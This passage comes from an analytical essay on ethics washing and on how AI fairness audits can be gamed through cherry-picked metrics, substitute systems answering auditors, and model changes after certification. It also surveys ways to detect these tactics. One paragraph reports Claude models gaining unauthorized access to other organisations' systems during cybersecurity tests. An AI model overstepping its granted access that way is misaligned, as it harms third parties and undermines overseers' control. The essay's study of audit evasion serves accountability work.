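The evidence is stronger when a company makes a specific, testable claim. IntelliVision sells face-recognition software that other companies build into home security systems. In its advertising between 2018 and 2024, it claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the advertising in *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

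The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, took action against IntelliVision in December 2024, alleging that the company had no adequate evidence for its claim about bias. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, the software was not among the 100 most accurate algorithms, and its rates of false positives and false negatives differed substantially by sex and race.

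IntelliVision settled, so no court has ruled on the FTC's allegations. In the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company "neither admits nor denies" them. The FTC made the order final in January 2025 by a 5–0 vote.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the count about bias because IntelliVision had claimed "zero" bias without defining bias. He wrote that the company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of the claim, and that a reasonable customer could take it to mean equal error rates. He also wrote that equal error rates are not necessarily the best definition of an unbiased system, and that he was not voting to adopt a definition.

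This reasoning would prevent a company from choosing a favourable metric after the fact. It would be even harder to satisfy for software that predicts behaviour. If a vendor advertised a risk score with "zero racial bias", a customer could reasonably expect both predictive parity and equal error rates. Where base rates differ, no realistic score has both, so the vendor would have to name the metric it meant or drop the claim. But Ferguson was writing only for himself, and a vendor that named its metric could still pick the one that favoured its product.

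The order bars IntelliVision for 20 years from claiming that its software is accurate or unbiased without competent and reliable testing, and requires it to keep records of the tests. It does not require the company to make the error rates more equal. IntelliVision could comply by removing the claims from its website while its software went on making more mistakes with some people's faces than with others'.

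### HireVue's account of its audit

HireVue, whose hiring tools appear in many of New York's published bias audits, had earlier commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). In a press release, HireVue (2021) announced ORCAA's conclusion that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined one ready-made assessment for students and others early in their careers. The release called it "a representative use case".

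The quotation about fairness is accurate. But ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that this use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging use case. The audit did not cover the assessments that HireVue designs for individual clients, and ORCAA relied on HireVue's statement that it had made the planned improvements.

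Several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterizing the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the company replied that it had published the full report and specified the audit's scope in its press release. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case and that the two companies had chosen one that overlapped substantially with what most candidates experience. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she could not comment on the audit.

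The press release and the audit report conflict on the word "representative". But HireVue published the report that allowed critics to notice this, which makes it less likely that the company planned to deceive. ORCAA's wording was also generous. It wrote that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age, although ORCAA examined one use case and, according to The Markup, did not look at the code or training data. Zuloaga said HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access.

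One improvement in the report shows how closing a gap can leave the effect on applicants unclear. About 5% of the recorded answers contained too little for the software to score, so HireVue sent them to a human reviewer. It did this because automatic scoring of such answers might disadvantage some groups. Analysis during the audit found that the share of answers sent to reviewers differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers to support accurate scoring, then let the software score them. This closed the gap in how often candidates of different ethnicities went to a human reviewer.

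It also meant that fewer of those candidates had a person look at their answers. ORCAA's report does not include the scores they then received, so readers can't tell whether they benefited. Other changes were easier to assess, such as HireVue's removal of features based on candidates' facial movements from its models, which had begun before the audit.

### Scores for kept and broken promises

Individual cases cannot show how often companies keep their word. In 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on AI, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Fifteen companies signed that year and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on them. A company got a point only if the researchers found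 sufficient evidence, in its own documents available by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

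A company scored zero if Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that it had kept a commitment, so a zero does not show that it broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also note that companies control their scores by deciding what to disclose. A company could gain a point by describing a security programme it had run for years, without making any model safer. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything either, since the company might have done the same without signing.

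A promise to publish a document is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

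Publishing a safety framework is also weak evidence of responsible conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. More seriously, they found that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards, for example, can decide afterwards that whatever it did was appropriate.

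The newest of these assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven independent experts to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas.

| Area | Indicators | Highest grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
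| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. The companies did best at sharing information and worst on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. Companies may find it easier to publish information than to solve the underlying problems, or the experts may have set a harder standard for existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. The experts also graded companies against the institute's criteria rather than the companies' own promises, so a low grade is not in itself evidence of ethics washing.

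### Promises that changed

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute adds that the same four companies once banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

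If a company rewrites a promise before acting against it, its conduct never contradicts its current claims. The company still enjoys a better reputation while keeping the promise requires no sacrifice, then withdraws the promise when that might change. Outsiders need the old versions to detect this, but Wang and colleagues note that companies often remove documents from their websites.

A company can have honest reasons for revising a promise. It may learn that a safeguard does not work, or conclude that if it paused alone, a less careful competitor would just take the lead. The second reason also suits the company, so it is more persuasive if the company made its original promise conditional on what competitors did.

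Anthropic's military work shows how much can depend on the exact wording of a company's limits. The company had the highest overall grade in the index, and it limits the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the reviewers criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) puts the death toll at around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but said that the use in question "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

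If the limit covers only weapons that act without a human decision, Amodei's answer is consistent with it. The objection is then that Anthropic set the limit in the wrong place. That is a serious moral criticism, but on the behavioural account it is not a charge of ethics washing. His other admission raises a different problem, because a company that does not know how a customer used its system cannot assure the public that the customer stayed within its limits. The public knows even less, so it cannot tell whether the limit constrained anyone.

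### What the charge can get wrong

Bietti was as worried about the critics of ethics washing as about the companies. She warned that their condemnation was turning into "ethics bashing", which trivializes ethics by equating it with company boards and self-regulation. Someone who dismisses ethics altogether loses the grounds for objecting to a powerless board, since the objection is that the company ought to treat people better.

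Accusations of ethics washing can also discourage openness. Only companies that claim to be ethical can be guilty of it, so a company can avoid the accusation by claiming nothing and commissioning no audit. Lawyers already have reasons to recommend this. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear that an audit will find a problem the company cannot fix, and that the company will then lose plausible deniability. ORCAA rightly gave HireVue credit for volunteering when most companies do not, but that does not excuse the word "representative".

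Sincere efforts can fail as well. A small ethics office may do excellent work on the few projects it has time to review, while the company releases its other products without ethics review. On the behavioural account, the company could still be ethics washing if it advertised the office as proof of its responsibility. It could remedy this by giving the office a larger budget or by making more modest claims about it. Calling the staff frauds would be inaccurate and might drive away the people most likely to improve the company.

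Even an insincere promise can be useful to critics. The FTC could act against IntelliVision because the company had put "zero gender or racial bias" in writing. Wang and colleagues took all 30 of their indicators word for word from the White House commitments. Promises are more useful when they include a number and a date, as a recent agreement between OpenAI and a regulator did.

In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that left its original non-profit in control of a new for-profit company. The same people held almost all the seats on both boards. The memorandum gave the non-profit a year to add one director who did not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. After his appointment, two of the non-profit's 11 directors were not on the company's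 board.

The critics who run the website *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", and suggested that the appointment was a public relations move. Its date doesn't show that, because OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October anyway. Their stronger point is that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors are still responsible for both the charitable mission and the company's returns to investors. But the memorandum required only one new director, and OpenAI appointed one. If the attorney general wanted most of the directors to be free of that conflict, the memorandum had to require it.

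## Detecting selective reporting in published results

A company can mislead people with accurate numbers by publishing only the favourable ones. The employer in the screening example could evaluate the same software in 96 ways, and a reader who sees one evaluation cannot tell how many others the employer tried. Several checks make such selection harder or easier to notice. They work only if the underlying data are real and describe the software in use, and most require the company's cooperation.

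### Registering the evaluation in advance

A company registers an evaluation by recording its choices with an outside party before it sees any results. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, list what an auditor of insurance prices should settle beforehand, including the fairness criterion, the protected attribute, the factors that may legitimately affect a price, the tolerances, the statistical formula and the sample. The auditor can later adjust anything the registered plan omits.

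Registration exposes a company that switches metrics after a bad result, because its report no longer matches its plan. But it would not reveal whether a company that already had the model and last year's applications had privately run all 96 evaluations and registered one that passed. A regulator could make this harder by requiring registration before the test data exist. In January, for example, the company would commit to testing the model on all applications received between February and April. Last year's results would still help the company choose an evaluation, but they would not guarantee a pass.

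A company can also start several audits and publish only the most favorable one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes rules for testing AI research agents, addresses this with an error budget, a total allowance for false positive findings. Starting a confirmatory audit uses up part of the budget, even if the company later abandons the audit. If an employer divided a 5% budget equally among five planned audits, each would have a 1% limit on false positives, so the employer would need stronger evidence to pass any one of them. The rule works only if an outsider counts the audits. In New York, the auditors whose clients paid for audits and then withheld the results could have supplied that count.

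Computer records can help show that the rules came before the results. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of language models in which each log records the version of the code that produced it, and a published list gives a digital fingerprint of each log. Altering a log later would change its fingerprint, but readers cannot use the fingerprints to detect a log that the company left off the list.

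Registered studies can depart from their plans too. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) discloses that the researchers planned to evaluate their sixty training runs only after all had finished, but their software evaluated each one as it finished. They therefore saw outcomes before making a correction and reaching a verdict. They reported no change to the scientific protocol in response to the outcomes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments to its own registered audit. A sceptical reader would have to examine those amendments to find out whether any favoured a particular result, but without registration the reader might not know they existed.

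Of these papers, only Huang and Hooker's concerns fairness. Registration is still voluntary in most AI research, and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), the field's publishing venues do not require it. Researchers in other fields say it can cause stress and lengthen projects, but they recommend it overall. A company that expects a bad result has little reason to register voluntarily, so a regulator or a large customer would have to require it.

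### Whom a correction favours

An uncertainty interval shows how much of a measured gap could be due to chance. It can reveal when a company or a critic is relying on a chance result from a small group. In 2023 Meding and Hagendorff wrote that, as far as they knew, none of the standard fairness packages calculated intervals by default. Cherian and Candès released a separate package, fairaudit, with *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), and it calculates intervals for many groups at once. An outsider can calculate a simple interval if the report gives each group's size and selection rate.

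The Bonferroni correction for many comparisons widens confidence intervals. This guards against false findings of bias, but it also suits a company that wants to find no disparity.

Suppose an employer's software advances 50% of 500 men and 42% of 500 women. The 95% interval for the eight-point gap runs from 1.8 to 14.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The employer then adds four unneeded comparisons, such as one between applicants with long and short surnames. Correcting for five tests lowers the significance level for each from 0.05 to 0.01. The interval for the gap between men and women widens to −0.1 to 16.1 points, which includes zero. The employer can now report no statistically significant difference between men and women, even though the software advances the same applicants as before.

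To prevent this, a registered plan should name both the groups and the correction. An auditor should also report the uncorrected interval so readers can see whether the correction changed the verdict.

An unsuitable formula can also widen intervals. Huang and Hooker tested whether a measure of local insurance losses was acting as a proxy for race in the prices of 34 Illinois car insurers, using quotes that ProPublica had published in 2017. The test compares the measure's apparent effect on prices before and after the analyst adds the area's racial make-up. Auditors usually treat the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same prices. By Huang and Hooker's calculation, this made the uncertainty about 12 times too large. The usual formula gave no significant result for any insurer, so an auditor using it in good faith could have cleared them all. Huang and Hooker's formula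 gave a significant result for all 34, and 16 also exceeded a minimum effect size that the researchers had chosen themselves.

### Making the company show that the gap is small

A significance test starts by assuming there is no disparity, so weak evidence favours the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an auditor can instead assume the system does not comply, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

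Huang and Hooker use equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation for showing that two medicines have nearly the same effect. The auditor first sets a tolerance. The company passes if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

The table shows the results of both tests for the eight-point gap, with a tolerance of ten points. Equivalence testing at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, so its intervals are slightly narrower.

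| People in each group | Comparisons corrected for | Is there a significant gap? | Has the employer shown that the gap is under ten points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | Yes (1.8 to 14.2) | No (2.8 to 13.2) |
| 500 | 5 | No (−0.1 to 16.1) | No (0.7 to 15.3) |
| 5,000 | 1 | Yes (6.1 to 9.9) | Yes (6.4 to 9.6) |
| 5,000 | 5 | Yes (5.4 to 10.6) | No (5.7 to 10.3) |

An employer can avoid a finding under the significance test by using few records and many comparisons, but both choices make the equivalence test harder to pass. If an overall pass required passing for every group, adding groups would only give the employer more chances to fail. The auditor would not need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a false overall pass would require wrongly passing a group that should have failed.

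The size of the allowed gap matters more once the burden of proof has moved. Huang and Hooker required price gaps between mostly minority and mostly white areas to satisfy both a ratio based on the four-fifths rule and a limit of 5% of the average premium, taken from a 2023 Colorado draft regulation on life insurance. After they adjusted for local risk and for location in Chicago, all 34 insurers failed, with annual gaps of $34 to $158. At least two of them, whose prices were about 9% higher in minority areas, were comfortably within the ratio limit and failed only because of the 5% limit. The data covered quotes for a single type of driver and left out many factors that insurers use, so the failures do not establish that any insurer broke the law.

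A fair system can also fail an equivalence test. In one simulation by Cherian and Candès, a method for certifying good performance certified only 14.5% of the groups that deserved it when the test set had 100 cases, and 71% when it had 1,600. A small employer might never have enough Native American applicants to pass, however well its software treated them. It could pool its records with those of other employers, but the combined result might hide a disparity in its own records.

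Presuming fairness has the opposite weakness. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, compare an "optimist", who presumes a model is fair, with a "pessimist", who presumes it is not. Suppose a fair model must be right at least 70% of the time for every group. By their formula, the optimist would accept a model that was right about only five of the ten people in a group, because the sample is too small to rule out 70%. In a group of 1,000 people, a model with 67% accuracy would fail.

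This could discourage a company from collecting data about minorities. But when Himmelreich and colleagues tested the idea on well-known datasets, the optimist's score tended to rise with more data. They retrained the models on each larger sample, and the models generally improved. A company that only tests a finished model on more people doesn't get this improvement, so it could still have an incentive to collect less data.

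The right burden of proof depends on the consequences of the verdict. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate of fairness worse than a false warning, so they demand stronger evidence for certificates. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* adds that falsely declaring a violation can also do harm, and proposes a strict test for formal findings and a more sensitive one for early warnings. In the example with 500 people in each group, a regulator could neither certify the software nor formally find that it exceeded the tolerance, but it could reasonably demand more data.

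Companies can adopt part of this approach. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a vendor's account of software that handles requests for insurers to approve medical care, uses significance tests only for initial screening. Its main assessment compares intervals with a predefined tolerance band. A reader would still need to know who chose the band and whether they had seen the results first.

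### Publishing the results that were set aside

A company that publishes every metric can no longer hide the unfavourable ones. Meding and Hagendorff want such a company to justify dismissing any of the results, and they add that the full set can reveal moral assumptions. For example, if a lender dismisses the false negative rate because rejected borrowers can easily go elsewhere, those borrowers can dispute that claim. But the company could still calculate all the metrics on the same favourable sample, or with the same merged groups.

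Individual records also let outsiders check groups that the published comparison left out. Because ProPublica had released its COMPAS data, Cherian and Candès could look beyond Black and white defendants and search for any group with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. Their method, which was meant to limit false flags to 10% of all flags, flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. They also found that high-risk predictions were less reliable for women, a disparity in the metric that Northpointe had used to defend the scores. A company may have good privacy reasons for not publishing such records, but it could give them to a regulator or to researchers under contract.

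A multiverse analysis also covers choices of data and grouping, but a company could leave out the evaluation that looks worst unless an outsider helps choose the options. The company also has to either run the analysis or provide its predictions and data on the people they concern.

The computation required is a weak excuse for refusing. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their 61,440 model designs identified almost the same major influences on fairness as the full set, with a correlation of 0.996. The sample was much worse at ranking the minor influences, and it could also miss the most extreme scores, which matter most to someone looking for a cherry-picked result. For a finished model with 28 evaluations, sampling is unnecessary.

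The full range also helps a reader judge a figure the company has already published. If that figure is the best of 28 different results, a random choice would have produced it only one time in 28. This is a reason to ask how the company chose, but it does not prove bad faith, since the company may have followed a convention or had a good reason.

### Ten recommendations for audit laws

Voluntary disclosure leaves the decision to the company, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend ten changes to laws that require audits. Archives matter because, as the team found in New York, some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could check the data they had taken from it, so they had to leave it out of their study.

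| Recommendation | Choice it removes or limits |
|---|---|
| Employers submit audits to a public central archive and post them at a standard web address | Making a published audit hard to find, or quietly changing it |
| Old audits stay online | Replacing a bad result with a better one |
| Audits use a standard, machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number, its date of first use and the period the data cover | Obscuring which software or period the audit describes |
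| Audits cover more groups, such as those defined by disability, pregnancy and age | Testing only the attributes that look fair |
| Auditors get greater access to the system | Deciding what the auditor may examine |
| Audits analyse missing demographic data, with uncertainty bounds and results for people whose group is unknown | Ignoring applicants who did not give their race or sex |
| Audits explain how the auditor combined the data, and use metrics that reflect real thresholds | Pooling away a disparity, or testing at a cutoff that nobody uses |
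| Published guidelines govern the auditor's overall conclusion | Declaring a "pass" by a private standard |
| Reports explain who reviewed the results and how the organisation makes decisions about bias | Leaving nobody responsible for a bad result |
| Agencies monitor compliance and enforce clear penalties, and employers register an audit before using a tool | Using a tool without an audit, or treating the fine as a cheap alternative |

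Without a version number, the researchers often could not tell whether the software had changed when a tool's results changed between 2023 and 2024. They also could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

The recommendations would also require vendors to provide access and records, and the agency to have enough staff to maintain an archive and investigate missing audits. Even then, an archive of finished audits would not include those that an employer paid for and withheld. If auditors told the agency whenever they started an audit, the agency could identify withheld audits. It could also detect employers that tried several auditors and published the most favourable report, a practice known as opinion shopping. Gerchick and colleagues mention opinion shopping but do not address it in their ten recommendations, and they acknowledge that adopting all ten would probably not be enough to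 make audits effective.

### When the law fixes the metric

A law can specify the metric, as New York City's hiring law does, so that companies can't pick whichever one favors them. Nobody then has to verify when a company chose its metric. Huang and Hooker note that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York State have also specified test statistics, although without naming the fairness criteria behind them.

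One objection to setting the metric in advance is that companies will optimize for it. New York, for example, measures the share of each group that scores above the median. A vendor could equalize those shares and still leave the highest scorers mostly male. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness metric should not reward a company for collecting less data or for making predictions it knows are wrong. A company can satisfy demographic parity by deliberately misclassifying people until selection rates are equal. A metric that multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the data rewards collecting less data. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a minority and 85% of people overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007, and the model passes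 a limit of 0.01. If the minority makes up 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14, and the model fails.

One proposal is to require a minimum level of performance for every group. A company could not pass by making the software worse for the better-off group, since that would not help a group below the minimum. But a model that was right for 95% of men and 71% of women would satisfy a 70% minimum, so the rule permits large inequalities. A regulator could fix the metric and also require companies to submit each group's results at several thresholds. Researchers could then calculate metrics that the company had not optimized for.

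## What an outside audit can establish

Checks on selective reporting work only if the published numbers describe the software in use. An outside auditor can't assume this, because the company being audited supplies nearly all the evidence. The best-known case of a company rigging such evidence is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars polluted far less in official tests than on the road.

Evidence can also misrepresent a system without anyone intending it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material for METR,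 a group that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An auditor who had checked the July announcement against the transcripts Anthropic had searched would have found it accurate but missed the fourth incident.

Outsiders who find a discrepancy often cannot tell whether it was deliberate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists. Critics later found that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study, which is a good reason to distrust the results even if the change was not deliberate.

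### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the company's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| A sample the company chose | The gap between groups in the sample | Whether the sample resembles everyone else |
| Answers to the auditor's own queries | How the system answered those queries | Whether ordinary users get the same answers |
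| All the decision records | The gaps for every recorded group and job in that period | Whether any records are missing, and how later versions behave |
| The code and the model itself | What the software does with any input the auditor tries | Whether this copy is the one in use, and what staff do with its output |

Each row leaves a question open that an honest company could usually answer, but an auditor couldn't tell its assurances from those of a dishonest company.

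When a company chooses the sample, an authority with access to the full records can test whether the sample is representative. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, found that using larger samples and combining such tests makes a misleading sample harder to pass off, but not impossible. The authority could also calculate the gap directly from the full records.

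An auditor who queries a system chooses the questions, but the company still supplies the answers, sometimes through an interface it has built for auditors. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that an auditor with no other source cannot detect when the company answers from a substitute system that meets the fairness threshold. More queries don't help, because every answer is consistent with a system that really is fair. In the paper's example, from the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what the public saw, which they could detect only because they had both sources.

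Access to the model and access to the records let auditors find different problems. The auditors who read pymetrics' code did not see the disparities that applicant records later showed, but an auditor with only the records could not have discovered that staff were able to skip the bias test.

### How much can change after the audit

Even a perfect audit describes a system at one moment, and the company may change the system the next day. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) defines an audit as manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap stays within a chosen margin of the true value for every model the company might switch to that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The paper assumes that the auditor knows which family of models the company uses.

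*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how far an audit can fall short of this standard if the company could use any model. In the paper's setting, an auditor checks a model's decisions on B records out of a fixed set. The company may then deploy a different model, as long as it makes the same decisions on those B records. The paper measures unfairness by the gap in selection rates between two groups.

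A change to one person's decision widens the gap only if it selects someone from the favoured group whom the certified model rejected, or rejects someone from the other group whom it selected. Let N be the number of people in these two categories together. In a group of s people, each such change widens the gap by 1/s. By checking B records, the auditor can rule out at most B of the N changes, which leaves at least N − B. If s_max is the size of the larger group, each remaining change adds at least 1/s_max, so in the worst case

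increase in the gap ≥ (N − B)/s_max

When B is larger than N, the bound is zero. When the two groups are the same size, it is exact.

Suppose an employer's software assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 500 of the men and 400 of the women. The gap in selection rates is 0.1. N is the 500 rejected men plus the 400 selected women, or 900.

| Records checked (B) | Worst-case increase in the gap | Resulting gap |
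|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 900 | 0 | 0.1 |

The table's figures apply when the auditor checks only records from those 900 people, which is the most protective choice. A random sample of 600 of the 2,000 records would include about 270 from that group, and the worst-case increase would be about 0.63 instead of 0.3. But the random sample gives a much better estimate of the certified model's gap. Verma and colleagues prove that, in general, an audit rules out fewer later changes if the auditor also requires the checked records to reflect the model's overall gap.

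These figures are an extreme worst case, in which the company can build a model that makes any combination of decisions and the company wants the widest possible gap. Few companies would want that. A company is more likely to deploy a model it finds cheaper or more accurate and not care that the gap is wider.

Ordinary models also have less freedom. A logistic regression applies the same few weights to everybody, so it cannot treat unchecked applicants very differently while making the same decisions about the checked ones. Verma and colleagues tested this with records of students' performance, German credit applicants and COMPAS defendants. For each set of checked records, they searched for the most biased model that still agreed with the certified one. Its gap was consistently well below the theoretical limit. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression could change very little once the auditor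 had checked more than about 50 records. The theoretical limit is therefore a reason not to treat a certificate as permanent, but it is a poor guide to how much a typical model's gap will grow.

Despite the bound, a small audit can still measure the gap well for the model that made the sampled decisions. A random sample of 400 men and 400 women is enough to estimate it to within about seven percentage points, at the 95% confidence level.

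### Evidence from outside the company

The simplest way to avoid a misleading sample is to have the auditor draw it at random. The company then has to give the auditor a complete list of decisions, which raises privacy concerns and may be expensive if several vendors hold the records. A random draw also can't show whether decisions are missing from the list. To check that, the auditor needs a separate count, such as the number of applications that a job website forwarded to the employer.

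An auditor can also use private data to check a company's system. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied an auditor who already knows the right answer for some people, such as whether each person has a job. The auditor asks the system about these people and checks whether its answers are equal across groups and about as accurate as a good model's should be. If the system looks fair but makes more mistakes than expected, the company may have altered its answers for the audit.

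The paper proves that this gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor will accept as plausible, so the auditor can't rely on a public dataset the company also has. Private data helps only up to a point, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes that honest models make (on about 10% to 20% of the cases in these experiments). The method also fails if the auditor's data shows no gap between the groups, because answers that look fair will then match the data too.

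The team tested the method on Minnesota census records, predicting who was employed, and on photographs of celebrities. A dishonest company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 queries to 5,000, the gap the company could hide shrank to zero in one of four cases, recognizing whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy, so all good models are about equally accurate and an unusual number of errors stands out. In the other three cases, the company could still hide some of the gap however many queries the auditor sent.

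The method is better suited to tasks where the truth is easy to establish, such as checking whether face-recognition software identifies people correctly. Hiring is harder to audit this way because an auditor would struggle to find out whether rejected applicants were qualified.

The experiments assumed a company that receives all the queries together and recognizes them as an audit. An auditor could make the audit harder to recognize by sending queries one at a time and without warning, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify companies in advance.

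With a second source of data, an auditor doesn't need to know the right answer. The auditor can compare what the company says it decided about a person with what that person was told. For example, rejected applicants could forward their rejection emails. The people who respond would not be a representative sample, so their emails would give a poor estimate of the gap between groups. The emails could still expose an interface that does not describe the real system, because the auditor is comparing two records of the same decision.

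If the auditor could match the two sources perfectly, one contradiction would be enough to show manipulation, but real sources rarely match that well. The two-source paper tested cross-checking on the Adult census records, with an auditor who had to infer sex from people's names and was right 94.2% of the time. When 127 of the 750 queries were cross-checks, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

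An honest company would produce about seven mismatches in those 127 checks because the name method is wrong 5.8% of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation would need about a dozen mismatches to justify suspicion. With a 70% chance of detection, the audit would still miss three in ten dishonest companies. It can therefore identify companies that deserve a closer look with only 127 checks, but passing it is weak evidence that a company is honest.

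The auditor must get the matching method's error rate from a source other than the company. If the company supplies it, the company can make real contradictions look like ordinary noise, and the paper proves that the check is then useless. The paper also recommends separate verdicts on whether the system is unfair and whether the company misrepresented it, because either can be true without the other and each would need a different response from a regulator. A mismatch might have an innocent cause that the auditor did not allow for, such as a software update between the two records.

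### Repeat checks after release

The bound that Verma and colleagues proved depends on the company knowing which records the auditor has checked before it chooses what to deploy. The company loses this advantage if the auditor keeps a copy of the certified model and checks it against real decisions made later.

In the example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, checking 600 records before release still allows the gap to grow by 0.3. That requires at least 300 changed decisions, or 15% of the total. If the auditor picks 20 decisions at random after release and runs the same applications through the certified copy, the chance of finding at least one difference is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. Increasing the gap by 0.1 requires changing at least 100 decisions, or 5%, and the auditor would need about 60 checks for a similar chance of finding a difference.

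These checks need few records, but the later decisions must be genuine, so the auditor again needs a source outside the company. The software must also give the same answer when it receives the same input twice, which language models often do not. Finally, the auditor must keep a working copy of the model, which vendors may refuse to provide because it contains trade secrets.

If the system in use differs from the one that was audited, the certificate no longer describes it. The difference would not prove bad faith, since companies regularly update their software for good reasons. If companies had to report each update, an auditor could distinguish an announced change, which calls for a new audit, from one the company concealed.

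### Proving which model answered

Cryptography lets an auditor check the model without receiving a copy. The company first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes every number in the model without revealing any of them. With each answer, the company then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the committed model generated that answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users currently cannot reliably tell from a model's output whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money.

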